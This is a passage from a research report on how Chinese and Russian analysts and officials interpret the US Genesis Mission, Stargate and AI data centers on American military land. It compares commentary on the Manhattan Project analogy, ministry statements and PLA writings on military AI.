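Li thinks the Genesis Mission is a response to China. Trump's order names no country, but Li finds its urgency "clearly aimed at challenges from China". Li argues that Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen kept improving despite US limits on chip exports. Washington then realized, on this account, that export controls and big technology companies' spending would not be enough, and that it was missing AI for science. The government had to act because companies avoid long-term basic research, which brings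 them poor returns. Li overreaches in one place, by claiming the order admits that American science lags behind China's, since the order doesn't mention China.

Li argues, however, that the comparison with the Manhattan Project "just doesn't fit". The wartime project was secret and had one clear goal, which it could reach by concentrating resources on a set of physics and engineering problems. AI for science has no single end point. It improves through repeated work on data, algorithms and computing, and no country can keep the technology to itself because people, money and ideas cross borders. Li also doubts that a central national platform can steer discovery, since new ideas come from so many places, and cites China's progress with restricted chips as evidence that AI progress depends on more than computing power.

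Li expects the competition to be a "protracted war" rather than a sprint. Mao Zedong gave his 1938 lectures on outlasting Japan almost the same title, and a Chinese reader would almost certainly notice the similarity. The phrase sounds belligerent, but someone who expects decades of competition, with no single breakthrough to end it, has less reason to fear any one American project.

The essay also describes practical obstacles. The Trump administration has cut federal research funding while counting on AI, and its time in office is limited. Training AI and running automated experiments take a lot of electricity, which an aging grid may not supply. Agencies, laboratories, universities and companies would have to share data and intellectual property that they would rather keep to themselves. Li concludes that the Manhattan label is "little more than a political rallying point" and may hide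 these problems.

The essay could obviously serve to persuade American readers that their export controls have not worked and that their new program is in trouble. An institute close to the intelligence service might want to tell them that whether or not it believed it. Still, Li did not play down the rivalry, and did not accuse Washington of militarizing AI, even though the White House had made that accusation easy by bringing up the atomic bomb. Li's doubts about money and continuity have also held up well. A year later, Gil was saying much the same about his own program.

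### Zhang Zhipeng: from owner to tenant

Li objects that a centralized state effort is the wrong way to develop AI. In a South China Morning Post column from the same month, *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang Zhipeng argues that Genesis is hardly a state effort.

In the 1940s, Zhang writes, companies such as DuPont and Chrysler took part, but the federal government seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents. With Genesis, the government has gone from a "sovereign owner to a mere tenant". The evidence comes from the order, which directs the Energy Secretary to secure access to proprietary datasets, meaning that somebody else owns them. The order also calls for clear policies on who will own and sell the results. Zhang counts six places where it makes its tasks "subject to available appropriations", and calls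 the mission an unfunded mandate. That would explain why the order has the department look for resources among its industry partners.

This reading is perceptive, but "tenant" describes only part of Genesis. The government owns the laboratories and their supercomputers, and is a customer mainly for AI models. The wording on appropriations is standard, so the count of six is weak evidence by itself. Zhang was still right about the money, because Congress later rejected most of what the White House requested.

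The Chinese scholars Feng Kaidong, Wei Ying and Zhao Tingting (2026) make a longer argument of this kind in *漫长的历史瞬间* ("A long historical moment"), though Genesis is not their subject. The essay, published in October in the ideas magazine *Beijing Cultural Review*, describes how government, finance, industry and research supported one another in postwar America. The federal government funded 67% of the country's research and development in 1964. From the 1970s, investors wanted quicker returns and factories moved abroad, and manufacturing employment fell from 19.6 million in 1979 to 12.8 million in 2019. The three scholars argue that the state has now returned in the name of national security and is using executive power to replace cooperation that no longer happens by itself.

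When Huxiu carried it on November 24, the introduction opened with the previous day's news that Nvidia's board had restored Jensen Huang as chief executive after consulting senior officials. American newspapers reported that Trump had personally pushed for this. The editors asked why state power was reaching so directly into a listed company. That is a good question to ask about Nvidia, which will supply the chips at Portsmouth. A say in who runs a company falls far short of ownership, but it is more than a tenant normally has.

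### "The Manhattan of the AI era"

Other Chinese writers readily use the Manhattan label. On August 6, 2026, Huxiu ran an article by Guancha's technology column, Xinzhi Guanchasuo, titled *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) ("The United States formally launches the Genesis Mission") and subtitled "the Manhattan of the AI era".

The article under that headline is mostly about who won Genesis grants, and it reveals no secret weapons. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Idaho National Laboratory leads the showpiece, Prometheus, which is meant to use AI to design, build and run nuclear reactors at least twice as fast as now. The article calls Genesis a research project comparable to the Manhattan Project, but soon attributes the comparison to American officials. It describes the aim as building the world's fastest machine for scientific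 discovery, and states outright that Genesis is not about training a bigger chatbot. Its four references are all American: Trump's order, an Energy Department announcement, the department's list of grants and a report in the journal *Science*.

The author also counts the projects led by Livermore (ten) and Sandia (six) without mentioning that both laboratories design nuclear weapons, which could have supported presenting Genesis as a military program. Scientific American, by contrast, put the weapons work in its headline.

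Part of the explanation may be that "Manhattan Project" has different connotations in China. The country built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs in the 1960s and launched a satellite in 1970, and it still celebrates the effort as "two bombs, one satellite", a model of what a determined state can do. A Chinese science writer who calls a foreign program a Manhattan Project may therefore mean it almost as a compliment. Translation also strengthens the link, because the usual Chinese name for Genesis, 创世纪计划, ends in the same word for "plan" or "project" as the Chinese name for the Manhattan Project, 曼哈顿计划. Some outlets use a word for "mission" instead, which removes the similarity.

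Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai, one of China's leading state universities, take the comparison more seriously, and describe Genesis as "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project" in *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Yao Xu, an associate professor, is secretary-general of the university's center for AI governance, Xin Yanyan is its deputy secretary-general, and the other three authors are research assistants. They posted the Chinese original on WeChat, so it was first meant for Chinese readers.

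They accept the analogy because of the scale of the organization and the strength of the policy behind it. Genesis, they write, uses national power to bring together data, computing, talent and institutions and to make AI the core engine of discovery. They call the data a "strategic force", but one for advancing basic research and new technology. They published in January, before Congress had dealt with the budget, and seem to have taken the order's ambitions more or less at face value.

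### The Academy of Sciences study

The most thorough Chinese work on Genesis does not use the analogy. *对美国创世纪计划26个挑战的关键问题及AI解决方案的分析* ("An analysis of the key problems and AI solutions in the 26 challenges of the US Genesis Mission"), by Zhang Zhixiong, Zhang Na and colleagues (2026), examines the Energy Department's challenges one at a time. All six authors work at the academy's National Science Library, and they posted the study as a preprint on March 20, a month after the department released its list.

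For each challenge, the study records the practical need, scientific difficulty, specific questions, point of attack, general way AI is supposed to help and techniques involved. It then sorts the 26 challenges into six fields to identify the overall strategy. It ends with lessons for China's own national strategy on AI for science, treating the Genesis Mission as a competitor's program to learn from in designing a similar one.

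The academy's researchers also examined the weapons work. One of the six fields in *Analysis of Key Issues and AI Solutions for the 26 Challenges*, read here in an automatic English translation, is nuclear energy and nuclear security, which includes deterrence. The paper covers the digitizing of old weapons records and the plan to speed the handoff from designers to factories with a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of the weapons complex. It also concludes that the American strategy draws strength from linking the national laboratories, the nuclear security system and high-performance computing.

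The translation is poor and in places even calls Genesis by the name of an earlier Energy Department initiative, so its exact wording is weak evidence. It still shows that people at a Chinese state institution have read the warhead challenges closely. They treated these challenges as one branch of a science program, alongside reactor design and basic nuclear research, and drew advice on running research from the program as a whole.

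### America as China's imitator

Chinese commentary from the summer and fall of 2026 repeatedly makes a different claim, that Washington has begun to copy Beijing. It responds to a White House report of July 21, *Science: A New Golden Age*, which proposed reorganizing federal research and named Genesis as a flagship.

Yang Yanqing and An Xu (2026) call Genesis a national flagship project in *美国重磅战略报告重写科研底层逻辑* ("A major US strategy report rewrites the logic of research"), an article in Yicai, a state-owned financial news outlet in Shanghai. Yang directs a research center at ShanghaiTech University, and An is an AI commentator. They write that, from one angle, the White House plan echoes and follows China's "whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates the country's resources on a goal it has chosen, as it did to build the atomic bomb and later to win Olympic medals.

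The White House gave Chinese analysts some grounds for reading the Genesis Mission as a state effort. Guancha's *就算冷战，美国也没碰到中国这样的* (2026) ("Even in the Cold War, America never met anything like China") relayed a South China Morning Post story on a White House report. In it, the White House wrote that Beijing takes research decisions at the highest level and can quickly concentrate resources on technologies of national importance. It added that China was moving fast to combine AI with experimental equipment, and that the United States must do the same. American officials justify Genesis by pointing to a Chinese state effort, and Chinese writers then describe Genesis as a state effort that China has to answer. These arguments can reinforce each other even if neither country has a secret AGI program.

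A second Guancha article, which Huxiu carried as *AI时代美国科研体系的急转弯* (2026) ("The sharp turn of American research in the AI era"), presents Genesis as a national "operating system" for science that would get 40,000 researchers working together. It mentions the Manhattan Project only as an example that supporters of the reform use to argue that great breakthroughs need national will. Critics reply that research without a set purpose may lose its funding. The article also notes that the administration requested about $181.4 billion for research and development in fiscal year 2026, roughly 6% less than the year before, with energy research down by about half. Such cuts would be unusual at the start of a wartime mobilization. Guancha and Huxiu both present the American reform as a useful reference for China and suggest that China's research model is converging with America's.

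Zhu Yanmei (2026) is the most alarmed of these writers, though Zhu does not discuss Genesis in particular. In *白宫发布《科学：新的黄金时代》* ("White House releases *Science: A New Golden Age*"), Zhu sees an "American version of the whole-nation system" and a technological cold war that is becoming permanent policy. Zhu nevertheless recommends freeing Chinese scientists from bureaucracy, tolerating failure, using factories as laboratories and offering open scientific infrastructure to developing countries.

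Yang and An give similar advice. They say China should connect its scientific computing and data, build automated laboratories around large models, try out protected funding for ideas that divide reviewers, and move investment to earlier stages. They also want it to champion open scientific data and attract researchers from abroad. Much of this comes from the White House plan, though Yang and An regard the US reform as partly copied from China.

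### News reports and "super intelligence"

The remaining three items are mostly news. Wang Fang (2026), in *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布* ("First AI research grants under the US Genesis Mission announced"), summarized the report in *Science* for *China Science Daily*, a newspaper that belongs to the Academy of Sciences. Wang reports that the Energy Department committed a little over $250 million to the first 278 projects. All but one received between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months of work. Wang adds that the White House had promised more than $5 billion without making clear where the money would come from or how long it would last.

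Huxiu's summary box above the "Manhattan of the AI era" article mentions over $5 billion in federal funding right after the 278 projects, which suggests that the projects share that money. The article itself says the sum is for the whole program. Someone who read only the box would think the grants total about twenty times their real amount. Errors like this may lead more readers to see the program as a new Manhattan Project than any argument does.

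DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段* (2026) ("US AI-for-science strategy enters implementation") reported in August that the Energy Department would work with companies, laboratories and universities on a family of open-weight science models, which anyone could download and run. DeepTech, a commercial technology outlet, took this as a step from strategy to practice. The plan to release the models is also a rather strong sign that Genesis is not a secret race toward AGI, since a government running one would have little reason to give its models away.

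In October the financial news service Cailianshe used the term "super intelligence" in the headline of *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”* (2026) ("Nvidia pledges $1 billion over five years for US 'super intelligence'"). Its editor explained in the text that technology companies were increasingly using the term for AI because the Trump administration preferred it, and described Genesis as a research platform. Nvidia's resources were to go to universities, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve government missions.

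Readers of other outlets may have got a different impression. A week later, *Greater Bay Area Review* published Mei Yang's (2026) *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"), with a subtitle about America turning AI into a national project for strategic competition. The editors introduced the renaming as one of several measures that had raised AI's place in national strategy. Mei's headline is not one of the eleven because it is about American AI policy in general, but it comes closer to the Manhattan Project reading than any of them.

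### The eleven items compared

The coding below is based on each item's headline, opening and main points, and ignores passing remarks. It excludes Tooze's column in Caixin because he is not a Chinese analyst.

| Item | Author's post or outlet | Accepts the analogy? | Goal of Genesis | Stresses military use? | Response for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Yan, Dec. 2025 | Institute director at CICIR, close to the security ministry; in English | No | Science, to outcompete China | No | None |
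| Zhang Zhipeng, Dec. 2025 | Column in a Hong Kong newspaper; in English | No | Science | No | None |
| Xin and colleagues, Jan. 2026 | Fudan University center | Yes | Science | No | None |
| Zhang Zhixiong and colleagues, March 2026 | Academy of Sciences library | Not used | Science | Covers it, as one field of six | Imitation |
| Guancha, July 23 | Nationalist news site, relaying a Hong Kong paper | Not used | Science, to compete with China | No | None |
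| Guancha, July 24 | The same site, also on Huxiu | Only as supporters' argument | Science | No | Mild imitation |
| Wang, July 28 | Academy of Sciences newspaper | Not used | Science | No | None |
| Guancha, Aug. 6 | The same site, on Huxiu | Yes | Science | No | None |
| DeepTech, Aug. 9 | Commercial technology outlet | Not used | Science | No | None |
| Yang and An, Sept. 29 | University center director and a commentator, in state-owned media | Not used | Science, within a wider reform | No | Imitation; open cooperation |
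| Cailianshe, Oct. 9 | Financial news service | Not used | Science | No | None |

Two items accept the comparison and two reject it. The two that accept it are no more likely than the others to see AGI or a military purpose in Genesis. Three items recommend that China learn from Genesis, and none recommends putting any pressure on the United States.

Eleven items are weak evidence of what Chinese analysts think. Three come from Guancha, which leaves nine separate sources, and several of those mainly repeat American news. Even if the nine were a random sample of Chinese commentary, finding no military or AGI reading among them would show only, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 28% of the commentary takes such a view. They are not a random sample, because search engines favor large public sites and specialists in military affairs tend to publish elsewhere.

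The sample shows that reading the Genesis Mission as a science program is respectable in China, since sources ranging from an institute close to the intelligence service to a commercial website do so. The absence of calls for pressure is the least informative finding, because no Chinese analyst would openly advise sabotaging an American facility. The silence about AGI is a little more informative, since the subject is not taboo. Chinese media discussed AGI and attacks on data centers freely in September 2026, when Kankan News reported on an American proposal to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centers. In June, scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published a collection, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), that includes a comparison of the two countries' paths to AGI. They favor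 dialogue, which the two governments had agreed to start when their leaders met in Beijing in May.

### Where Chinese analysts did see a push for AGI

One study from a state institute comes close to describing a state AGI program, but it is about Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025. In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("Challenges and lessons of the US Stargate Project for China's AI development"), Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025) write that Stargate is meant to combine the efforts of government, companies and research institutions, speed up the development of AGI and so secure American technological dominance. Both work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that advises the government on science strategy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology commissioned the project that produced their paper.

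The paper overstated the government's role, since private companies and investors were to supply the money. It was right about AGI, which OpenAI exists to build. Together with the commentary on Genesis, the paper suggests that Chinese analysts look for AGI in the work of American companies trying to build it and regard the Energy Department's Genesis Mission as a science program. The public evidence roughly supports that reading.

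Li Shushu and Yang expected tighter technology restrictions, fiercer competition in world markets and a struggle over talent. They believed that Washington was helping to drive a race to AGI, but they recommended self-reliance and diplomacy: China should master core technologies, spend more on research, attract specialists home and play a larger role in writing international rules. They wrote in April 2025, however, before OpenAI and SoftBank turned to Energy Department land in Ohio.

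## What do Chinese official and military sources say about US AI computing for the armed forces?

By late 2026, Chinese analysts could draw on detailed public reporting about AI on US military land. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reported on November 29 that the US Army was inviting bids for 25-year leases at nine bases in nine states, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. Bids are due by January 18, 2027. The Army will consider a power plant without a data center but not a data center without a power plant, so it seems to want the electricity at least as much as the computing.

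Chinese officials have complained repeatedly about how the US armed forces use AI, but it is hard to find any complaint from them about where the computers are located.

### One report about the bases

The only Chinese report found on the base data centers comes from Wallstreetcn, a commercial financial news site. Li Jia (2026), in *“以土地换算力”* ("Land for computing power"), described the Army's first two deals in August. In March the Army had conditionally chosen the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion, and the companies would pay for everything from construction to removal. The Fort Bliss data center is due to start running in fiscal year 2027 and the Dugway one in 2029.

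These deals serve the military more directly than the Air Force leases do, because the Army is to receive computing in exchange for the land. Li Jia adds that the Army eventually wants campuses that combine commercial computing, the processing of sensitive military data and their own power supply. Despite the military uses, Li Jia writes mainly about land, cost, electricity and water, much as an American business reporter might.

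The projects are also fairly small. Paducah's developers expect to spend about $100 billion on a 1.8-gigawatt campus and its power supply. At that rate, $2 billion would buy about 36 megawatts, less than half of what the three fastest laboratory supercomputers draw together. The true figure could be much higher if tenants bring their own chips.

Li Jia's article turned up in five searches aimed at the PLA Daily (the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, or PLA), the armed forces' website and the Chinese defense press. The other results were mostly American pages, and none contained comment on the bases from a Chinese ministry or officer. The searches did not cover Foreign Ministry remarks about the sites, the journals of the military universities, or Chinese comment on the leased Energy Department land, so an official statement may well exist among these.

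Beijing has not made the bases a prominent public grievance, but its silence is weak evidence that Chinese officials are unworried. Ministry spokespeople mostly answer reporters' questions, and perhaps no reporter has asked about the bases. Beijing would also have good reason to keep quiet if it regarded the sites as possible targets. Complaining would be awkward too, since some of the organizations building China's own AI data centers have military ties.

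### What the ministries object to

On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked the Defense Ministry about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies and its use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against military AI without limits, against using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, and against letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies. He said these uses could lead to a loss of control and even to the world of *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which AI-controlled robots fight humans. The bilingual text of his answer does not mention data centers.

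The nationalist state newspaper Global Times chose a different line for its headline, *国防部：反对用AI优势谋求绝对军事霸权* ("Defense Ministry opposes using an AI lead to seek absolute military hegemony"). This emphasis on the balance of power is closer to the fear behind the Manhattan Project reading, that one country could use AI to put itself beyond challenge.

The Defense Ministry held this position well before Washington offered any land. In a ministry transcript from November 30, 2023, another spokesman, Wu Qian, opposed using an AI lead to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Jiang repeated that sentence almost word for word and sharpened it by adding the phrase about hegemony. The addition also had a precedent in a 2021 paper for the United Nations, in which China asked states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

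The Foreign Ministry's recent statements mostly defend Chinese companies. In Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026), the spokesperson Mao Ning attributes China's progress to self-reliance and calls for more cooperation with the United States. Five days later, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about American AI companies that call Chinese AI a threat by saying that spreading such talk was in nobody's interest, according to a summary on the portal China.com. An earlier complaint, in July, was about trade, as China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reports.

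Defense Minister Dong Jun had an obvious opportunity to mention the bases in September at the Xiangshan Forum, China's main annual security conference. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* reports that he called for cooperation on AI and warned against exclusive blocs and a "zero-sum mindset".

The harshest statement that month came from outside the government. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that Washington was "weaponising and militarising AI" and that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) attributed the warning to "China" in its headline, though Gao was not speaking for the state. He proposed using open-source AI to weaken American dominance by giving everyone else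 good models, although his sentence about dominance, read alone, could be taken as a threat to stop an American project by force.

### The Pentagon's contracts

Chinese commentators have paid more attention to the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies than to its land. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run their most advanced AI on its classified networks. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported the deals the next day. In June, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, whose scholars had likened Genesis to the Manhattan Project, addressed limits on American military AI in *Drawing the Line* (2026). The paper opens with the Pentagon's account of the agreements, including its hope that AI will "augment warfighter decision-making".

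Jiang Tianjiao, a research fellow at the same center, spoke to China Daily in March, after the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let its model Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Fudan Development Institute's *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* ("Jiang Tianjiao on Anthropic and the risks and governance of military AI") carries the interview. Jiang thinks models like Claude are too unpredictable and unsafe for lethal autonomous weapons, and that American military AI could set off an arms race.

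Two of the eight companies are also involved at Portsmouth, OpenAI as the tenant and Nvidia as the chip supplier. To a suspicious reader in Beijing, the Pentagon agreements would be better evidence of a state AGI program than the old uranium plant is, because they connect a company that is trying to build AGI to the armed forces, wherever its computers are.

| Date | Who | Standing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
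| Nov. 30, 2023 | Wu Qian, Defense Ministry | Official | Rules for military AI |
| March 2026 | Jiang Tianjiao, Fudan University | Individual view | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |
| March 11, 2026 | Jiang Bin, Defense Ministry | Official | American use of AI in war |
| May 2, 2026 | Xinhua | State media, news report | Pentagon agreements with eight companies |
| June 10, 2026 | Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | University center | The same agreements |
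| July 27, 2026 | China Daily | State media | Threatened sanctions on Chinese AI firms |
| Aug. 2026 | Li Jia, Wallstreetcn | Commercial media | Data centers on Army bases |
| Early Sept. 2026 | Victor Gao | Individual view | American militarization of AI |
| Sept. 9, 2026 | Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry | Official | Claims that China copies American AI |
| Sept. 14, 2026 | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Official | Claims that Chinese AI is a threat |
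| Sept. 16, 2026 | Dong Jun, Defense Minister | Official | Cooperation on AI |

### The account from 2024

Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), two scholars at Shanghai International Studies University, give a fuller Chinese account of American military AI in a long article written before the siting program existed, *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The trend toward AI in US military strategy and its effects"). It appeared in the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank that advises the city and national governments. The views are the scholars' own, though the Ministry of Education funded the project behind the article.

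In their account, the United States believes its military lead is shrinking and has long looked to technology for the answer. They say it therefore uses AI to join its services into one force, merge its intelligence systems and strike particular people and targets precisely. Their evidence is mostly budgets, strategy papers and reorganizations. Liu and Li note, for example, that the Pentagon's research budget rose from $112 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $130.1 billion in fiscal year 2023, and that it had more than 600 AI projects under way in 2021.

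They also describe Washington as building a "military-industrial-scientific complex". Their examples are an Air Force program with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an Air Force office that seeks ideas from small firms, and a 2021 bill to recruit people from companies and universities. They mention the national laboratories only in passing, as partners of a new AI security center at the National Security Agency. They do not mention AGI or the location of data centers.

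The last part of the article matters most for the question of preventive pressure. States cannot be sure of one another's intentions, Liu and Li argue, so great powers tend to assume the worst about a likely rival. Each invests more in military AI for safety and ends up less safe, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. They then give three reasons why AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening certain retaliation:

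1. A country hit by a surprise attack from autonomous weapons may not be able to tell who sent them, and so would not know whom to punish.
2. AI makes existing attacks deadlier and creates new kinds. If attacks are hard to trace, states may attempt more of them.
3. The contest tends toward "winner takes all", because the side with the better technology may be able to attack its rival from a level that the rival cannot reach.

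The first reason seems weak for the largest attacks, because very few countries could disarm a nuclear power and the victim would have a short list of suspects. It is more convincing for small attacks, such as damage to a power line or a cooling system. The third reason comes close to the belief that would make a rival's AI project intolerable. Even so, Liu and Li recommend nothing like sabotage. They want China to keep talking to the United States to avoid an arms race, and to speed up its AI industry and modernize its security forces in case talking fails.

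In 2024, chatbots and similar models took up only a few lines, about a Pentagon task force that was exploring them. By 2026, Chinese commentators were often writing about Claude, OpenAI and the terms on which companies sell their best models to the Pentagon. Chinese writing on military AI now says more about the companies pursuing AGI, though the commentators came to them through an interest in weapons and contracts.

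### Data centers behind the front line

In *强军利器的人工智能技术* ("AI technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military"), an article in an automation journal, Sun Bolin (2026) gives his view of what data centers are for. Sun, a major general born in 1936, spent much of his career at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and writes as an adviser to the Chinese Association of Automation. The article is one veteran's opinion, but 13 of its 41 references are to the PLA Daily, so it is a fair guide to what the military press was discussing in 2025.

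Sun writes that large AI models need big buildings, a lot of maintenance and a lot of energy, while a modern command post should be small, mobile and dispersed. He therefore proposes keeping the models in data centers and "model bases" far to the rear, where they would serve many command posts at once. Each post would shrink to a few key people because machines would do much of the staff work. He concedes that AI models for command have not yet had a real breakthrough.

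An officer who thinks this way might see a data center at Fort Bliss or Fort Bragg as part of a command post, though this is an inference, since Sun does not discuss the American sites. Sun also urges China to develop theories, tactics and weapons for defeating an enemy's AI because, he argues, every military technology has eventually met a countermeasure. He describes defeating enemy AI as part of winning a future war. He does not recommend attacking it in peacetime or name data centers as targets.

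Sun's interest in the American armed forces is partly admiration. He reports that a US Army system for forecasting ammunition needs was right 74% of the time, compared with 25% for the method it might replace.

Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, found that other PLA writers were also concerned with data and fast decisions, which they expected to determine who wins future battles. Morris and Gao also report that China was giving its military-industrial facilities new legal protection because it was worried about spies. So Beijing does care about the location of its own facilities.

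### Expecting America to do as China does

Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", companies, universities and the armed forces are supposed to share technology, people and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of the commission that runs it in 2017. Sun wants the policy to go further in military logistics, with joint science parks and shared infrastructure, energy supply and AI research.

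The policy has visible effects on China's own data centers. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counted 856 organizations involved in building them and found that at least 88, about one in ten, had documented ties to the PLA, defense manufacturers or bodies under American sanctions. Both publishers have an interest in a high number, since Strider sells such intelligence and SCSP campaigns for the United States to win the technology race. The sanctions category may also include organizations with no connection to the armed forces. Even so, one in ten is enough to show that a commercial data center in China may have military partners.

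The PLA is also a large customer for AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has collected 2,857 notices of AI-related Chinese defense contracts from 2023 and 2024 (*China's AI Arsenal*, 2026). Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that some Chinese researchers had used commercial American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train AI for defense.

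Someone who works in this system could easily assume that the American one is similar. Intelligence analysts call this mistake mirror-imaging, which means filling gaps in their knowledge of a rival with what their own side would do. A Chinese analyst who sees a private company building on an American base may think the private ownership is a formality, because in China it might be. Liu and Li already use China's term "military-civil fusion" to describe the Air Force office that collects ideas from small firms.

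The Chinese term may instead simply describe what the Americans do, since American officials were promoting "civil-military integration" in the 1990s and Chinese planners studied their example. The Pentagon's eight agreements support this reading. Mirror-imaging is more likely to mislead on whether a company can refuse. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, which would be very hard for a Chinese company to do to the PLA. But the government then punished Anthropic, and an analyst in Beijing could reasonably cite the episode as proof that American companies must also obey in the end.

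If Chinese analysts do think like this, it may help explain why they say so little about the sites. An analyst who assumes that the Pentagon can use any large American data center has little reason to care whether a particular one is at Fort Bliss or on private land in Dallas.

### Do Chinese leaders think AGI is near?

According to CSET, China's leaders expect AI to play a central role in future wars. They could expect this without believing that AGI is close or that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. Their published plans are mostly about getting people to use existing AI.

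China's main AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It calls for using AI in industry, science, public services and consumer goods, and sets a target of 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. In a speech that Sun quotes, Xi similarly lists China's advantages in AI as plentiful data, a complete range of industries and a huge market. These would help spread AI through an economy, but a leader preparing to race for AGI would probably have talked more about chips and researchers.

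Chinese officials have also shown signs of interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, said China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The city of Beijing issued measures to promote it the next month. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the Politburo made its statement five months after ChatGPT came out, so it may just have meant large language models.

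The armed forces' interest is easier to establish. In January 2025 the PLA Daily ran an article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, which Sun lists among his references. Sun describes AGI as comparable to human intelligence and asks whether it would change the nature of war, which has always meant using violence to make an enemy give in. He leaves the question open, but thinks the technology may go beyond people's present understanding of war and that whoever sees where it is going has a better chance of seizing the initiative. He also warns against treating AI as a god and insists that people still come first. He gives no date for AGI and does not suggest that an American lead would be final.

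Most of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, because Sun submitted his article in September 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the leadership may have changed its mind. The searches did not reach the full five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026, or Xi's later speeches. China's emphasis on applications is also an imperfect guide to how close its leaders think AGI is, because a country short of advanced chips has reason to concentrate on using AI well either way.

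## How do governments and analysts outside China read the American projects?

Outside China, the comparison with the Manhattan Project has spread largely through news reports that repeat what the White House said. dev.ua's *Trump launched the "Manhattan Project" in AI. What is the "Genesis Mission"?* relayed it to Ukrainian readers, and Red Hot Cyber's *Trump Launches Genesis AI Mission to Revolutionize US Science* (2025) relayed it to Italian readers. Summaries of an American announcement are a poor guide to what people in Ukraine or Italy think, so the comparison of countries below leaves out both.

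Russia, Japan, Britain and South Korea have said or signed more. All but Russia are American allies and can hope to share in the projects.

### Russia objects to a word

The most direct Russian comment came from deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov. Lenta.ru's *В решении Трампа увидели отход от принципа человекоцентричности* (2026) ("Trump's decision seen as a departure from human-centeredness") reports that on October 12, 2026, he said Washington's attempts to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" were causing concern. He said that putting people first meant keeping human control over important decisions and developing AI for human benefit, and that the Americans were moving away from this. Moscow also saw the new name as part of an American drive for "victory in the AI race".

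The Department of Energy had just used the name "Super Intelligence" for 18 new Genesis grants in its October 8 announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). But Alimov's reported remarks do not mention Genesis, federal land or nuclear weapons.

Alimov treated a label that the department applies to almost any predictive software as a sign that Washington was giving up on human control. He may have misunderstood the label, or understood it and found the complaint useful. He responded mildly, saying that technology and resources were becoming concentrated in a few states and corporations, and that Russia favored sovereign equality, non-interference and AI developers' respect for national laws. Requiring developers to obey local law would be of little use to a government that thought it faced a secret military project.

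President Vladimir Putin has used stronger language about military AI in general. Kommersant's *Приятно познакомиться, ИИ-царь!* (2026) ("Nice to meet you, AI czar!") reported in October that he had called limits on AI in security "a question of humanity's survival". The article covered Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a working group on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI.

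### Putin's case for a Russian effort

Putin mostly talks about AI to argue for building it in Russia. A few days before Trump launched Genesis, he told a conference in Moscow that AI could be "one of the largest technological projects in human history", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin*. He was arguing that Russia must avoid critical dependence on foreign systems and needs a full range of its own generative AI, not comparing AI to the atomic bomb. He discussed nuclear technology as a source of electricity, saying that Russia planned to mass-produce small nuclear stations, some of them floating, and had unique ways of powering data centers.

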